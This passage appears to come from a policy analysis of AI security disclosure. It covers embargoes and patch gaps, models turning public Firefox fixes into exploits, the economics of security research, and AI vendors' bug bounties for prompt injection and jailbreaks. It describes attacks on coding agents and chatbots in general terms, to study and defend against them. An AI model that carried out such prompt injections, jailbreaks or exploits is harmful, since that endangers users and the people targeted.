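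A warning without the exploit details falls between the two. If it raises *q* from 10% to 20%, because attackers now know roughly where to look, the year's loss is 0.2 × 0.4 × $10,000 × 365, or $292,000. That is less than under secrecy, even if the vendor fixes nothing. Rehberger suggested a warning of this kind for Devin's customers.

The formula leaves out the downsides of the precautions, which may be large if an agent is useful mainly because it can read private files. It also omits what other vendors and future buyers learn from a detailed report. Vendors can more easily dismiss a warning without evidence, so a researcher may have to show the details to someone trustworthy even when the public doesn't see them.

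### Products that update themselves and models that can't

In the studies of ordinary software, much of the harm came after the fix was released, while users put off installing it. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. The rating agency Moody's found that flaws attackers were already exploiting took a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

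A chatbot that runs on its vendor's servers avoids this delay. The vendor changes the system once and every user has the new version, with no patch for attackers to download and study. Publishing exploit details after such a fix endangers almost nobody, so the vendor has little reason to ask for more delay. But outsiders have to take the vendor's word that the fix works, or pay to test the product again.

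Programs that run on a user's own computer fall in between. Researchers at Backslash Security studied past flaws in Claude Code, including one that let an AI agent leave a backdoor on the user's machine. CyberScoop noted that anyone with automatic updates turned on would have received the secure version. Other AI products rely on their users to update them. Digital Today, citing Google's M-Trends 2026, reported that attackers were using a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure.

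Models that anyone can download are the hardest case. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* compares them with closed models, in which the nonprofit FAR.AI had found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many topics. Vendors can still patch closed models. The calculation for a jailbreak of an open model resembles the one for an unfixable prompt injection, except that the victims usually aren't users and can't take precautions. That lowers *w* and strengthens the case for withholding details.

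The deadline also puts less pressure on the vendor when the flaw is a jailbreak, because λ may be smaller when the victims aren't customers. Embarrassment partly makes up for this, since a famous chatbot that gives dangerous instructions gets a lot of press.

### Embargoes and the patch gap

AI tools are now changing how often attackers rediscover a flaw and how quickly they can exploit one. In spring 2026, maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, began arguing about the consequences. Many projects handle flaw reports under embargo, keeping them secret while they prepare a fix.

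In April, the maintainer Jeremy Stanley wrote on the oss-security mailing list that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and stop using embargoes for it. Alan Coopersmith replied in May that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that run the internet's address system seemed to agree. Jacob Bachmeyer reasoned that secrecy takes work and can delay the patch, and that it achieves little if somebody else can find the same flaw with the same tool. If that person is an attacker, users are under attack while the maintainers keep the flaw secret.

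In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, ROI AI (2026) objected that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. It accepted that a project could work on a fix in public if it left out the sensitive details. Bachmeyer suspected that he was arguing with a marketing bot, but the objection deserves an answer whoever wrote it.

Theory gives Bachmeyer some support. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker. In that game, disclosing flaws through updates can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. AI makes searching easier, even for people without access to the best models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that recent open models performed about as well in the institute's tests as closed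 ones released four to seven months earlier.

An experiment by Epoch AI that October bears on ROI AI's compromise. It concerned the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the version containing it ships. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues, 2026) describes giving such fixes to GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Visiting a web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on a user's computer.

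Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Epoch AI paid for the work, including more than $100,000 for all the Firefox experiments. Similar spending on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, so public fixes alone might not have been enough to build them. The team reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

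Leaving sensitive details out of a public fix now offers much less protection than it used to, because attackers can work backwards from a patch more quickly. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit, and the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream describes an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after disclosure.

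Such attacks also don't require a skilled team. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one person used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open model, to exploit two flaws in print-management software four days after the flaws were disclosed. The security firm GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

These are some of the fastest known cases. Lbath and colleagues studied the wider record, examining more than 300,000 published flaws and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. The number of disclosures more than doubled in 2026, but neither the time from report to fix nor the time from disclosure to attack changed noticeably. Attackers may be concentrating on a few valuable targets, and changes from the newest models may not show up in the records yet.

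The maintainers' and Epoch AI's recommendations seem to conflict. Dropping embargoes makes sense if attackers can easily find the flaw, while Ament and colleagues advise keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. A short embargo that ends when the fix is released would largely address both concerns. This could mean an embargo of a few days for a hosted AI product, and a quick warning to users for a prompt injection that has no fix.

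Shorter deadlines work only if someone has time to meet them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) that AI has made possible flaws easy to find, while people still have to check the reports, review the patches and release them. Mozilla, which has paid staff and its own automated tools, fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026. A volunteer project with a similar backlog might miss a shorter deadline, leaving its users with a public flaw and no fix.

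## Whether public scrutiny of AI security is a public good

Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox experiments, and every browser maker, system administrator and attacker can read the results for free. People who want others to fund such work often call it a public good, but some products of security research fit the exact economic definition much better than others.

### The two conditions

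A public good has to meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces to Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave. It must be non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, as with music but not a grain of rice. It must also be non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop non-payers from using it. Someone who pays for a streetlight, for example, can't keep the neighbors from seeing by it. Either a government or a company can provide a public good.

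Some goods meet only one of the conditions. A film in a cinema is non-rival, but the cinema can turn away people without tickets, so economists call it a club good. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool resource, because nobody can keep other boats out and every catch leaves fewer fish. Technology can also change a good's type. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology let stations shut out non-subscribers.

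| Product of the research | Non-rival? | Non-excludable? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | Yes | Yes | Public good |
| Private report | Yes, among defenders | No | Club good |
| Patch | Yes | Usually not | Club good that also helps outsiders |
| Test dataset | Only until vendors train on it | Only after publication | Club good while secret, close to a common-pool resource afterwards |
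| Deterrent effect of being watched | Yes | Yes, among the product's users | Local public good |

A published finding is the clearest case of a public good. Any number of developers can read Rehberger's posts about Devin, and he can't limit them to people who paid him.

Someone who finds a flaw can restrict a private report to the vendor or to paying subscribers. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, describe two firms, iDefense and Tipping Point, that bought reports of flaws and passed them to the vendor and to their own customers at the same time, so the customers could adjust their defenses before anyone else. Such a broker benefits from attacks on non-subscribers, because they make a subscription look more valuable. *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (2020) cites a model by Kannan and colleagues in which the broker always has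 an incentive to leak the flaw. If the buyer is a spy agency, a private report is also rival, because each additional person who learns of the flaw makes it less useful for spying.

A patch costs almost nothing to copy, but a vendor can limit it to paying customers. It still helps people who don't have it, because attackers can't so easily use a patched computer against them. Users tend to give this positive externality little weight. The economist Hal Varian observed in 2000 that people might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own disk, but not to stop it from attacking a company's website. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) gives the example of a patch that slows down a computer's processor. Each user gains by leaving it off and hoping everybody else installs it.

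A test dataset, such as a collection of prompts for measuring how often attacks succeed, loses value once it is public, because vendors can train their models on it. The models may then pass the test without resisting new attacks any better. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe a similar problem with the metrics used to build AI systems, which people can game once they know them. They know of no good parallel to this problem in ordinary security research.

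Public scrutiny has a deterrent effect because vendors take more care when they expect outsiders to test their products. Anderson and Moore give an example from banking of what happens without such pressure. US banks had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually just insist that their cash machines were secure. The British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud, apparently because staff became careless when they knew that complaints would go nowhere. Bad publicity is a weaker threat than having to pay refunds, but it may also make vendors more careful. All of a product's users share this benefit. Researchers' time is rival, however, since an hour spent testing a famous chatbot can't also be spent testing a hospital's.

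### The argument for outside funding

The usual argument has three premises:

1. Published findings help many people who did not pay for them.
2. Buyers can't judge the security of an AI product unaided, so vendors earn little by making a product secure or by paying outsiders to test it.
3. Publicity, consulting work and other private rewards don't pay for enough research.

If all three are true, researchers will do less of this work than users as a group would want, unless money comes from somewhere else. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) makes a broader version of the argument, comparing cybersecurity to vaccination and epidemic monitoring, which governments fund. The comparison suits published information better than cybersecurity as a whole, some of which is not a public good. A company's firewall mainly protects that company, and its security staff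 can't work in two places at once.

An example with invented numbers shows how the funding can fail. Suppose a year of thorough testing of a coding agent costs $60,000, and publishing the results would save each of its 20,000 users $10 on average. Together the users would save $200,000, so the testing is worth its cost, but no single user would pay $60,000 to save $10. They could share the cost at $3 each and come out $7 ahead. But any user who keeps the $3 still saves $10 if the others pay, and $3 is far too little to buy any testing if they don't. Each user therefore does better by not contributing, which economists call free riding, and the testing never happens.

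One large customer can solve part of the problem. If a company holds 8,000 of the 20,000 accounts, testing saves it $80,000, so it will pay for all the testing itself and everyone else will benefit for free. Similarly, in Varian's model where security depends on the sum of everybody's efforts, the participant with the most to gain relative to the cost does the work. But the company will stop testing too early. If a second round costs another $60,000 and saves $6 per account, it is worth $120,000 to all users together but only $48,000 to the company, so the company won't pay for it.

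People free ride less than this reasoning predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical experiment in which ten students each receive €10 and secretly decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. If everybody gives everything, each student leaves with €20, but a student who gives nothing while the others give everything leaves with €28. Purely selfish students would therefore give nothing. In practice, total contributions usually reach 40% to 60% of the best possible level, then decline as the game is repeated, though never to zero. Volunteers may likewise do a lot of security research at first and less as they tire of it.

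### Findings that help attackers, or only a few users

The two conditions concern who can use something, so it can meet both and still do more harm than good. Attackers also read published findings, and one attacker's use of them doesn't leave less for others. Willison (2026) relayed a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the OCaml programming language, whose website received attack attempts about ten minutes after a patch went up for discussion.

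In the example, testing costs $3 per user and saves $10, so publishing the results is still worthwhile if losses from the additional attacks it leads to are less than $7 per user. Those losses depend largely on whether the vendor can fix the flaw. If it can't, the research may still be worth funding if the researcher publishes only a warning. The first premise therefore supports paying for research more strongly than it supports publishing all the findings.

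Some findings help only one vendor's customers. The leaks Rehberger found in Devin mattered mostly to its users. These customers don't need to pool money for testing, because the vendor could pay for it out of their subscriptions. It is often hard to tell in advance, though, how widely a finding will apply. The flaw Mindgard found looked specific to Cursor, but Cymulate found the same type of flaw in products from three other companies.

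Other findings have changed the practice of a whole field. Companies and public bodies used to release records of people's behavior after removing the names, believing this made them anonymous. Hall and colleagues recount how researchers identified individuals in data from AOL, Netflix and other sources. Critics had warned of the danger, but organizations took it seriously only after seeing attacks that worked, and they now seem more reluctant to publish such data. That change benefited people who had never rented a film from Netflix, and probably few of them helped pay for the research.

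### The market for lemons

The second premise comes from George Akerlof's work on used cars. In Anderson and Moore's version, a town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer might offer the average value of $1,500, but nobody will sell a good car for that. Sellers withdraw the good cars, and the price falls to about $1,000.

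Every vendor tells customers that its product is secure. Customers can't check, so they won't pay more for one that is, and vendors do better by adding features than by spending heavily on security. Silfversten and colleagues note that many customers also care less about security than about convenience, at least for everyday apps, and suggest certification or labels as one remedy.

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, objected that the comparison with used cars fails because the seller of a security product doesn't know how good it is either. Anderson and Moore accept that this is often true of software vendors. A vendor that doesn't know its product is secure won't withdraw it for being worth more than buyers will pay, so Akerlof's explanation doesn't strictly apply. But the vendor still can't charge for security that nobody can see. If Grigg is right, outside research looks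 more valuable, because the findings inform the vendor as well as its customers.

AI tools may be bringing the software market closer to Akerlof's market for lemons. According to *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), automated scanning now gives vendors long lists of flaws that they have confirmed but not fixed. Customers can't see these lists, so Sistany proposes that they ask what share of the known flaws the vendor fixed before release. A vendor that found 100 flaws and fixed 60 would report 60%, but one that searched less carefully, found only the 60 easy ones and fixed them all could report 100%. He therefore wants vendors to state how they searched as well, though customers would still rely on the vendor's own account.

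Published findings supply some of the missing information, but they are a poor way to compare products. A product with no known flaws may be secure or just untested. Rehberger found flaws in every coding agent he reviewed, which is a good reason to be careful with coding agents but doesn't help a buyer much in choosing one. His record of which vendors replied and fixed their flaws is probably more useful.

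### Whether private rewards already pay for enough

Sales of a private good can fund a public one. Fees that shipowners paid at ports often funded British lighthouses, which any passing ship could see. Security firms such as Mindgard do something similar when they publish findings that advertise their paid testing.

Arrangements like this can be fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shopping center with free parking and a new rival next door that has none. The rival's customers use the center's free spaces, and the rival can charge lower prices because it has no car park to maintain. A security firm that published nothing could undercut Mindgard in the same way, but it would give up the advertising that publishing brings. Publishing is profitable only when the findings attract attention, so private incentives may fund many demonstrations of striking attacks and almost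 no retests of old fixes.

Sistany raises a more basic doubt about whether users need more research, since organizations already know of more flaws than they fix. He cites a Verizon report which found that in 2025 organizations had fully dealt with 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38% the year before. He acknowledges that these figures are about organizations installing patches. There are no comparable figures for vendors writing them. But a researcher would add very little by reporting one more flaw to a vendor that already had a backlog of a thousand confirmed ones.

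This is a strong objection to paying for more routine reports, which automated tools can produce cheaply. It is weaker against research that checks whether a fix works or shows that a whole design is unsafe. Sistany expects a backlog to include many design flaws, because vendors tend to make the cheap fixes first. The third premise is therefore plausible for these less glamorous kinds of research and doubtful for the rest.

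Outside money might also replace private spending instead of adding to it. Studies of public radio in the US found that each dollar from the government reduced private contributions by only 12 to 19 cents. The figure for security research could be quite different, because the private money there comes from security firms and not from radio listeners.

### Who examines open and closed systems

Vendors influence how much outside research takes place by deciding how easy their products are to examine. Security by obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued against it in 1883, writing that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy steals the system. Most security specialists agree with him, mainly based on experience. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, offer a mathematical argument for the same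 view.

Their model has two types of hackers. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad hackers exploit them or sell them to someone who will. Skill varies but has the same distribution in both groups. Bad hackers gain more from a flaw, which is realistic given what ransomware gangs can extort.

Systems are also either open, which cost nothing to examine, or closed, which cost an amount *k*. A vendor that keeps its code secret can still make a system more open in this sense by documenting it, promising not to sue researchers or paying for reports.

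Each hacker picks one system, or none, and the first to find a flaw in a system wins it. If *n* hackers examine the same system, hacker *i* wins with probability

pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + w(s₂) + … + w(sₙ)]

where *s* is a hacker's skill and *w* turns skill into a weight. A hacker with weight 3 competing against one with weight 1 wins three times out of four. A hacker who faces no competition always wins.

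Hackers weigh their chances on the two systems against the cost. If winning is worth *V*, the closed system is the better choice when

V × (chance of winning the closed system − chance of winning the open one) > k

Suppose a flaw is worth $10,000 to a good hacker and $40,000 to a bad one, and examining the closed system costs $5,000. Fewer people examine the closed system than the open one, so each has a better chance of finding a flaw, say by 30 percentage points. That advantage is worth $3,000 to the good hacker, who stays with the open system, and $12,000 to an equally skilled bad hacker, who pays the $5,000 to examine the closed one.

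Park and Park then look for an equilibrium, where no hacker would gain by switching systems. The hackers can't all be on the closed system, because any of them could move to the open one, win it without competition and save the cost. If they were all on the open system, a bad hacker could move to the closed one and win it for certain, which is worthwhile if the reward is at least twice the cost. So the hackers divide between the two. At some levels of skill, only the bad ones find the closed system worth the money, and they make up a larger share of the people examining it.

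Attackers can make up a larger share of the hackers examining one system than another without being more numerous. For example, if 100 equally skilled hackers include 20 attackers, ten attackers and ten good hackers might examine a closed system, while the other ten attackers and 70 good hackers examine an open one. An attacker would then find the first flaw half the time in the closed system but only one time in eight in the open system.

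Obscurity has one advantage in the model: nobody might examine the closed system at all. The simplest version, with two hackers, therefore compares the systems only when each has a winner. Park and Park remove that restriction in versions with many hackers of varying motivation and systems of different value. They prove that, with enough hackers, a good hacker is more likely to win an open system than a closed one, while the reverse is true for a bad hacker. The proof requires very high motivation to be more common among bad hackers than among good ones.

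The number of hackers needed can be small. If the number who examine a system averages five, the chance that nobody examines it is about 0.7%. Park and Park calculate that if one hacker in five is bad, between 6 and 4,303 hackers are enough, depending on the other assumptions. The highest figure applies when examining the closed system is expensive, skill matters a lot and good hackers are almost as motivated as bad ones. These estimates are cautious, so the true minimum is probably lower.

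### How well the model fits AI products

The proof depends on the assumption that open systems cost nothing to examine, though this has to be true for only some of the good hackers, such as those who come across a flaw by accident. If everybody faces even a small cost, the proof no longer works as it stands. With a very large number of hackers competing, only the most motivated would then examine any system, and the share of bad hackers could become the same across systems. Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer at realistic numbers of hackers, but haven't proved it. The assumption fits chatbots, which many people use for free and where they could stumble on a jailbreak, better than it fits a long and expensive test like Rehberger's of Devin.

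The model also stops when somebody finds the flaw. Park and Park call a system more secure if a good hacker is more likely to find the flaw first, assuming it can then be fixed. This definition makes sense for a coding error that the vendor can correct. If the flaw is a prompt injection with no complete fix, a bad hacker may still find and use it a week later. The result supports making AI products easy to test, but it doesn't settle whether researchers should publish exploit details for unfixed flaws.

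The model also leaves out AI tools that search for flaws. Park and Park think these tools could increase the number of hackers. Good hackers might also gain less from reporting, since overworked vendors fix fewer flaws, while bad hackers might gain more because attacks are easier to build. Either change in rewards would strengthen their conclusion. But AI may also make closed systems much easier to examine. If *k* fell close to zero, closed and open systems would differ little, and hiding a product would give it little protection and deter few good hackers.

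No one has tested the result on real systems, and doing so would be difficult because no one can observe how a closed product would have fared if it had been open. For now, the model shows that a common belief among security specialists follows from reasonable assumptions about money and effort.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy can help security, and Hall and colleagues, who favor openness, call the intuition behind obscurity technically correct. If a vendor takes every other precaution and also hides how the system works, attackers have more to figure out. Secrecy becomes dangerous when a vendor treats it as the main protection and neglects the rest.

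That kind of protection is also getting weaker. Sistany adopts an argument by Adam Chlipala that most software used to be safe because attacking it wasn't worth an expert's time. AI tools greatly reduce the expert time an attack takes. Some security certificates depend on the same calculation, allowing a product to ship with known flaws if exploiting them would take more skill and time than the expected attacker has. Certifiers review a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier.

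Opponents of openness in AI argue that companies invest heavily in algorithms and data, and may invest less if competitors can copy them. Hall and colleagues reply that software companies made the same argument for years, and that growing openness about security doesn't seem to have crippled their industry. The worry about copying is reasonable, but it hardly applies to public security research, because a researcher can test a chatbot for prompt injection without seeing the model's code or training data. Training data may also contain private information, which is a good reason not to publish it, whatever the effect on security.

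The misuse argument is harder to answer. Companies and some researchers fear that fuller disclosure of how AI systems work will help people use them for harm. Security specialists have generally answered similar objections to encrypted messaging, which criminals also use, by saying that it protects journalists and dissidents too. That reply works less well for a jailbreak that gets weapon instructions out of a model, because the exploit details themselves protect nobody. They may help a vendor improve its safeguards, but a private report would do that too.

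Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that AI security may have more in common with biosecurity than with computer security, because the flaws are similarly hard to fix. A biologist who finds a way to make a virus more dangerous can't expect anyone to fix the human body's vulnerability to it. The comparison works well for the most dangerous jailbreaks and for models that people have already downloaded. It is much less convincing for a coding agent that leaks passwords, because the vendor and its customers can both limit the damage.

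A vendor can disclose some information about a system and withhold the rest. Hall and colleagues favor disclosure in stages and don't demand that companies reveal every detail.

The security expert Bruce Schneier has warned that openness improves the security of open-source software only if people study the code and developers fix the flaws promptly. Similarly, a vendor can make research easier by dropping its legal threats and documenting its product, but it can't be sure that anyone will do the research.

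## What AI vendors pay for and what they exclude

Most AI vendors don't offer to pay outsiders to examine their products. Those that offer payment publish detailed rules about which flaws qualify, and researchers earn nothing for reporting an excluded flaw, however good the report is.

### How many vendors pay

The best figures come from a survey of 264 AI vendors by Piao and colleagues. They took the vendors' names from product lists kept by Gartner, a technology research firm, then looked for each vendor's reporting policy on bounty platforms, through web searches and on the vendor's own website. They found 168 policies and sorted every passage about AI by topic. They also used archived copies to trace how these passages had changed up to August 2025.

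Ninety-six of the vendors (36%) had no reporting channel that could be found, not even an email address for security problems. Another 8% gave an address and little else, 16% had an unpaid disclosure program, and 40% ran a bug bounty. Ten of the bounties were private.

Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that make the underlying models, about half mentioned them and only 8% had no reporting channel. Vendors of data science and machine learning platforms were the most likely to have no channel, at 68%, perhaps because attackers can't reach those products as easily as a public chatbot. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbor, compared with 18% of the rest.

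A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, yet the company had patched at least one prompt injection. But researchers can't tell in advance how such a vendor will treat their reports. Seven vendors refused AI flaws outright. The travel site Tripadvisor, the first vendor in the sample to mention AI in its policy, did so in 2018 to exclude its AI product.

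Gartner's lists favor established companies, and Piao and colleagues' preliminary checks suggest that smaller vendors using off-the-shelf AI haven't written rules for AI flaws yet. The share of all AI vendors with such rules is therefore probably below 18%.

### Which flaws qualify

The table gives the number of policies that explicitly include or exclude some of the main types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Include it | Exclude it |
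|---|---|---|
| Reaching other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without permission (authorization) | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the vendor's model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Tampering with training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 |

These figures come from small samples. The often-quoted 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks is based on 11 policies, so one more vendor accepting or refusing them would change it by several points. Still, the overall pattern is clear. Vendors nearly always accept flaws that their policies describe by result, such as one customer reading another's data. They are less consistent about flaws described by technique, and they mostly refuse flaws that consist of something the model wrote.

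The same flaw can fit more than one row. If a prompt injection makes a chatbot reveal a stranger's files, a researcher could report it as a prompt injection, which four vendors exclude, or as unauthorized access to data, which none exclude. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors should pay for reports of sensitive data leaks whether the data came out through a database attack or a language model.

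Who bears the loss may also explain part of the pattern. Nine of ten policies cover model theft, which takes the vendor's own intellectual property, while only three of 11 cover jailbreaks, which usually hurt people who aren't customers. Self-interest isn't the only possible explanation, though, because it is easier to agree that a model has been copied than that an answer is harmful.

Most of the AI failures that reach the news fall at the bottom of the table. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents involving these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about them. News coverage exaggerates the gap because journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired server. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these problems and share the data with outside researchers, though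 they don't ask vendors to pay for such reports.

### What the price lists show

Only 33 of the 264 vendors published bounty rates that applied to AI flaws. Twenty of them used one price list for all flaws, so a severe AI flaw earned the same as a severe flaw in ordinary code. Four paid less for AI flaws, possibly because they considered those flaws less serious or easier to find.

The other nine paid more for an AI flaw than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, often because they classed their AI products as core assets. But none of the 33 offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary one, so the top rewards gave researchers who could find both kinds no financial reason to choose AI flaws.

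### Whether the reasons for exclusion hold up

In the policies that Piao and colleagues sampled, vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted proof of a security impact, and seven considered the behavior normal for the product. Five objected that the flaws couldn't be reproduced reliably, and four accepted the risk as low. Only two said they couldn't patch the flaws, although that reason has had the most attention, partly because one of the two was OpenAI.

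Ten of the 14 policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it, so the lack of a complete fix need not stop a vendor from accepting them. Vendors can pay for a report that lets them limit the damage, even if the model remains vulnerable to similar attacks.

Google's objection to paying for jailbreaks is more practical. Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks and that Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. If two people submit differently worded versions of the same trick, someone has to decide whether the second is new, which is a good reason not to pay for jailbreaks individually. A vendor can avoid this problem by paying only for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on a whole set of questions chosen in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic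 both do this for questions about biological weapons.

Brown and Jaycox also point out that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, which makes its effect on users hard to assess. This argument is persuasive when the jailbreak only makes a chatbot swear. It fails when the session produces instructions for hurting other people, since the harm then happens where the vendor can't see it. It doesn't apply to prompt injection, because the victim is the person in the session.

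The people who handle reports have difficulty reproducing the results. According to Brown and Jaycox, Google's staff sometimes couldn't repeat a result even with a well-written report and a video. Closely related models answer differently, and a vendor may adjust a model between the report and the test. After a failed attempt, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries.

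Simple arithmetic gives an idea of the cost. Suppose a vendor wants a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once. If the attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the number of tries needed is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, a researcher needs five tries with an attack that works half the time, 29 with one that works 10% of the time, and 299 with one that works 1% of the time. At two minutes a try, that takes ten minutes, about an hour, and about ten hours, respectively.

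An attack that works only some of the time can still be very damaging. If an attacker emails a prompt injection that works 10% of the time to 1,000 people with AI assistants, it will succeed against about 100 of them. The problem for the vendor is the effort of checking such an attack. Instead of refusing every report below some success rate, a vendor could ask the researcher for a log of several hundred automated tries, or run the tries itself with a script.

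The remaining reasons depend on the facts of each case. GitHub, for example, accepts some risks as a trade-off between security and usability. All software involves such trade-offs, but customers bear much of this risk.

### OpenAI's three bounties

Piao and colleagues listed OpenAI among eight vendors that sent reports of AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI has changed its policies since the survey ended, and now has one bounty for ordinary security flaws, another for misuse and safety problems, and a private one for biological risks.

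OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023. Under its 2024 rules on the platform Bugcrowd, the company offered $200 to $6,500 for most flaws, with a maximum of $20,000. Model behavior was "strictly out of scope" unless it had a security effect that OpenAI could verify. In March 2025 the company raised the maximum to $100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

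The November 2026 increase left the highest base award, for exceptional critical findings, at $100,000 and raised the awards below it. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base award of up to $30,000. Bonuses for a high-quality report and for loyalty to the program can bring the total for an exceptional critical finding to $172,000.

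Actual payments have been much smaller. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports that by spring 2026 the security program had paid rewards for 417 flaws, and that its average payment over three months was $590.95. That is less than a quarter of the $2,725 participation cost estimated earlier for a finding like Rehberger's. Even if the November increase quadrupled the average, to about $2,400, it would fall short of that cost. However, many of the rewarded flaws were probably minor and quicker to find than Rehberger's, so some researchers may have profited from the program.

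OpenAI (2026) added the Safety Bug Bounty on March 25. It covers attacks in which hidden text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. It also covers other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account bans. The program excludes jailbreaks, and a prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify.

A researcher can earn at most $7,500 from this OpenAI program. SecurityWeek reports that to earn that much, the researcher must find a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and recommend ways to reduce the danger. OpenAI sets the amount at its discretion. Asking for recommendations is understandable when a flaw has no obvious fix, but it also shifts part of the vendor's work to the researcher.

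*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that favors more such bounties, calls the 50% rule far too demanding because a terrorist group would need only one successful attempt. The program's detailed rules are somewhat less strict than the announcement. They allow for less reliable attacks with a serious result if the researcher can show that the success wasn't a fluke.

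The post also counts only six rewarded reports, with a recent average of $250, the program's minimum. Quinn had found two in the first few days, averaging $500. The author thinks OpenAI's systems are most likely already fairly robust, but adds that few people may know about the program or that the company may be interpreting the rules narrowly to save money. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right, because the company doesn't publish what it rejected and why. Publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, as the author proposes, would take little effort and would spare researchers from testing for things that OpenAI won't reward.

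Some of the author's other suggestions would be expensive. Paying for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, even if it had worked only once, would bring in many reports that nobody could confirm. The post suggests using language models to grade these reports. It also suggests that vendors study whether their safety bounties make any difference, which would be worth knowing before they spend much more on the bounties.

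The third bounty does pay for jailbreaks. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary contest into the permanent Bio Bounty Program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Researchers have to apply, giving their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company still excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, so it evidently objects only to buying them through a program open to everyone.

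### Google, Anthropic and Microsoft

Google began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. In the first year, it received more than 140 reports and paid more than $50,000, Brown and Jaycox write. That is roughly $360 per report. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate in Google's other bounties. If only those reports earned money, the average payment was about $2,100. The similar rate is some evidence that AI reports are not much less useful than other reports, at least when the vendor excludes jailbreaks.

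The forum post describes Google's more recent terms. The company pays most for attacks that make its AI take harmful actions or leak private data. It also pays more for a flaw in an important product such as Search than for the same flaw in its note-taking tool NotebookLM. The maximum is $20,000. Google still doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text.

Anthropic runs an ordinary security bounty and a separate one for universal jailbreaks. The top reward for jailbreaks was $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025, and is now $35,000, according to the post. Researchers must apply or be invited, show relevant experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a talented beginner has no obvious way to join. The post suggests a trial environment where people without credentials could show what they can do.

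| Program | Pays for | Top award | Open to | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in its products and systems | $172,000 with bonuses | Public | With OpenAI's permission |
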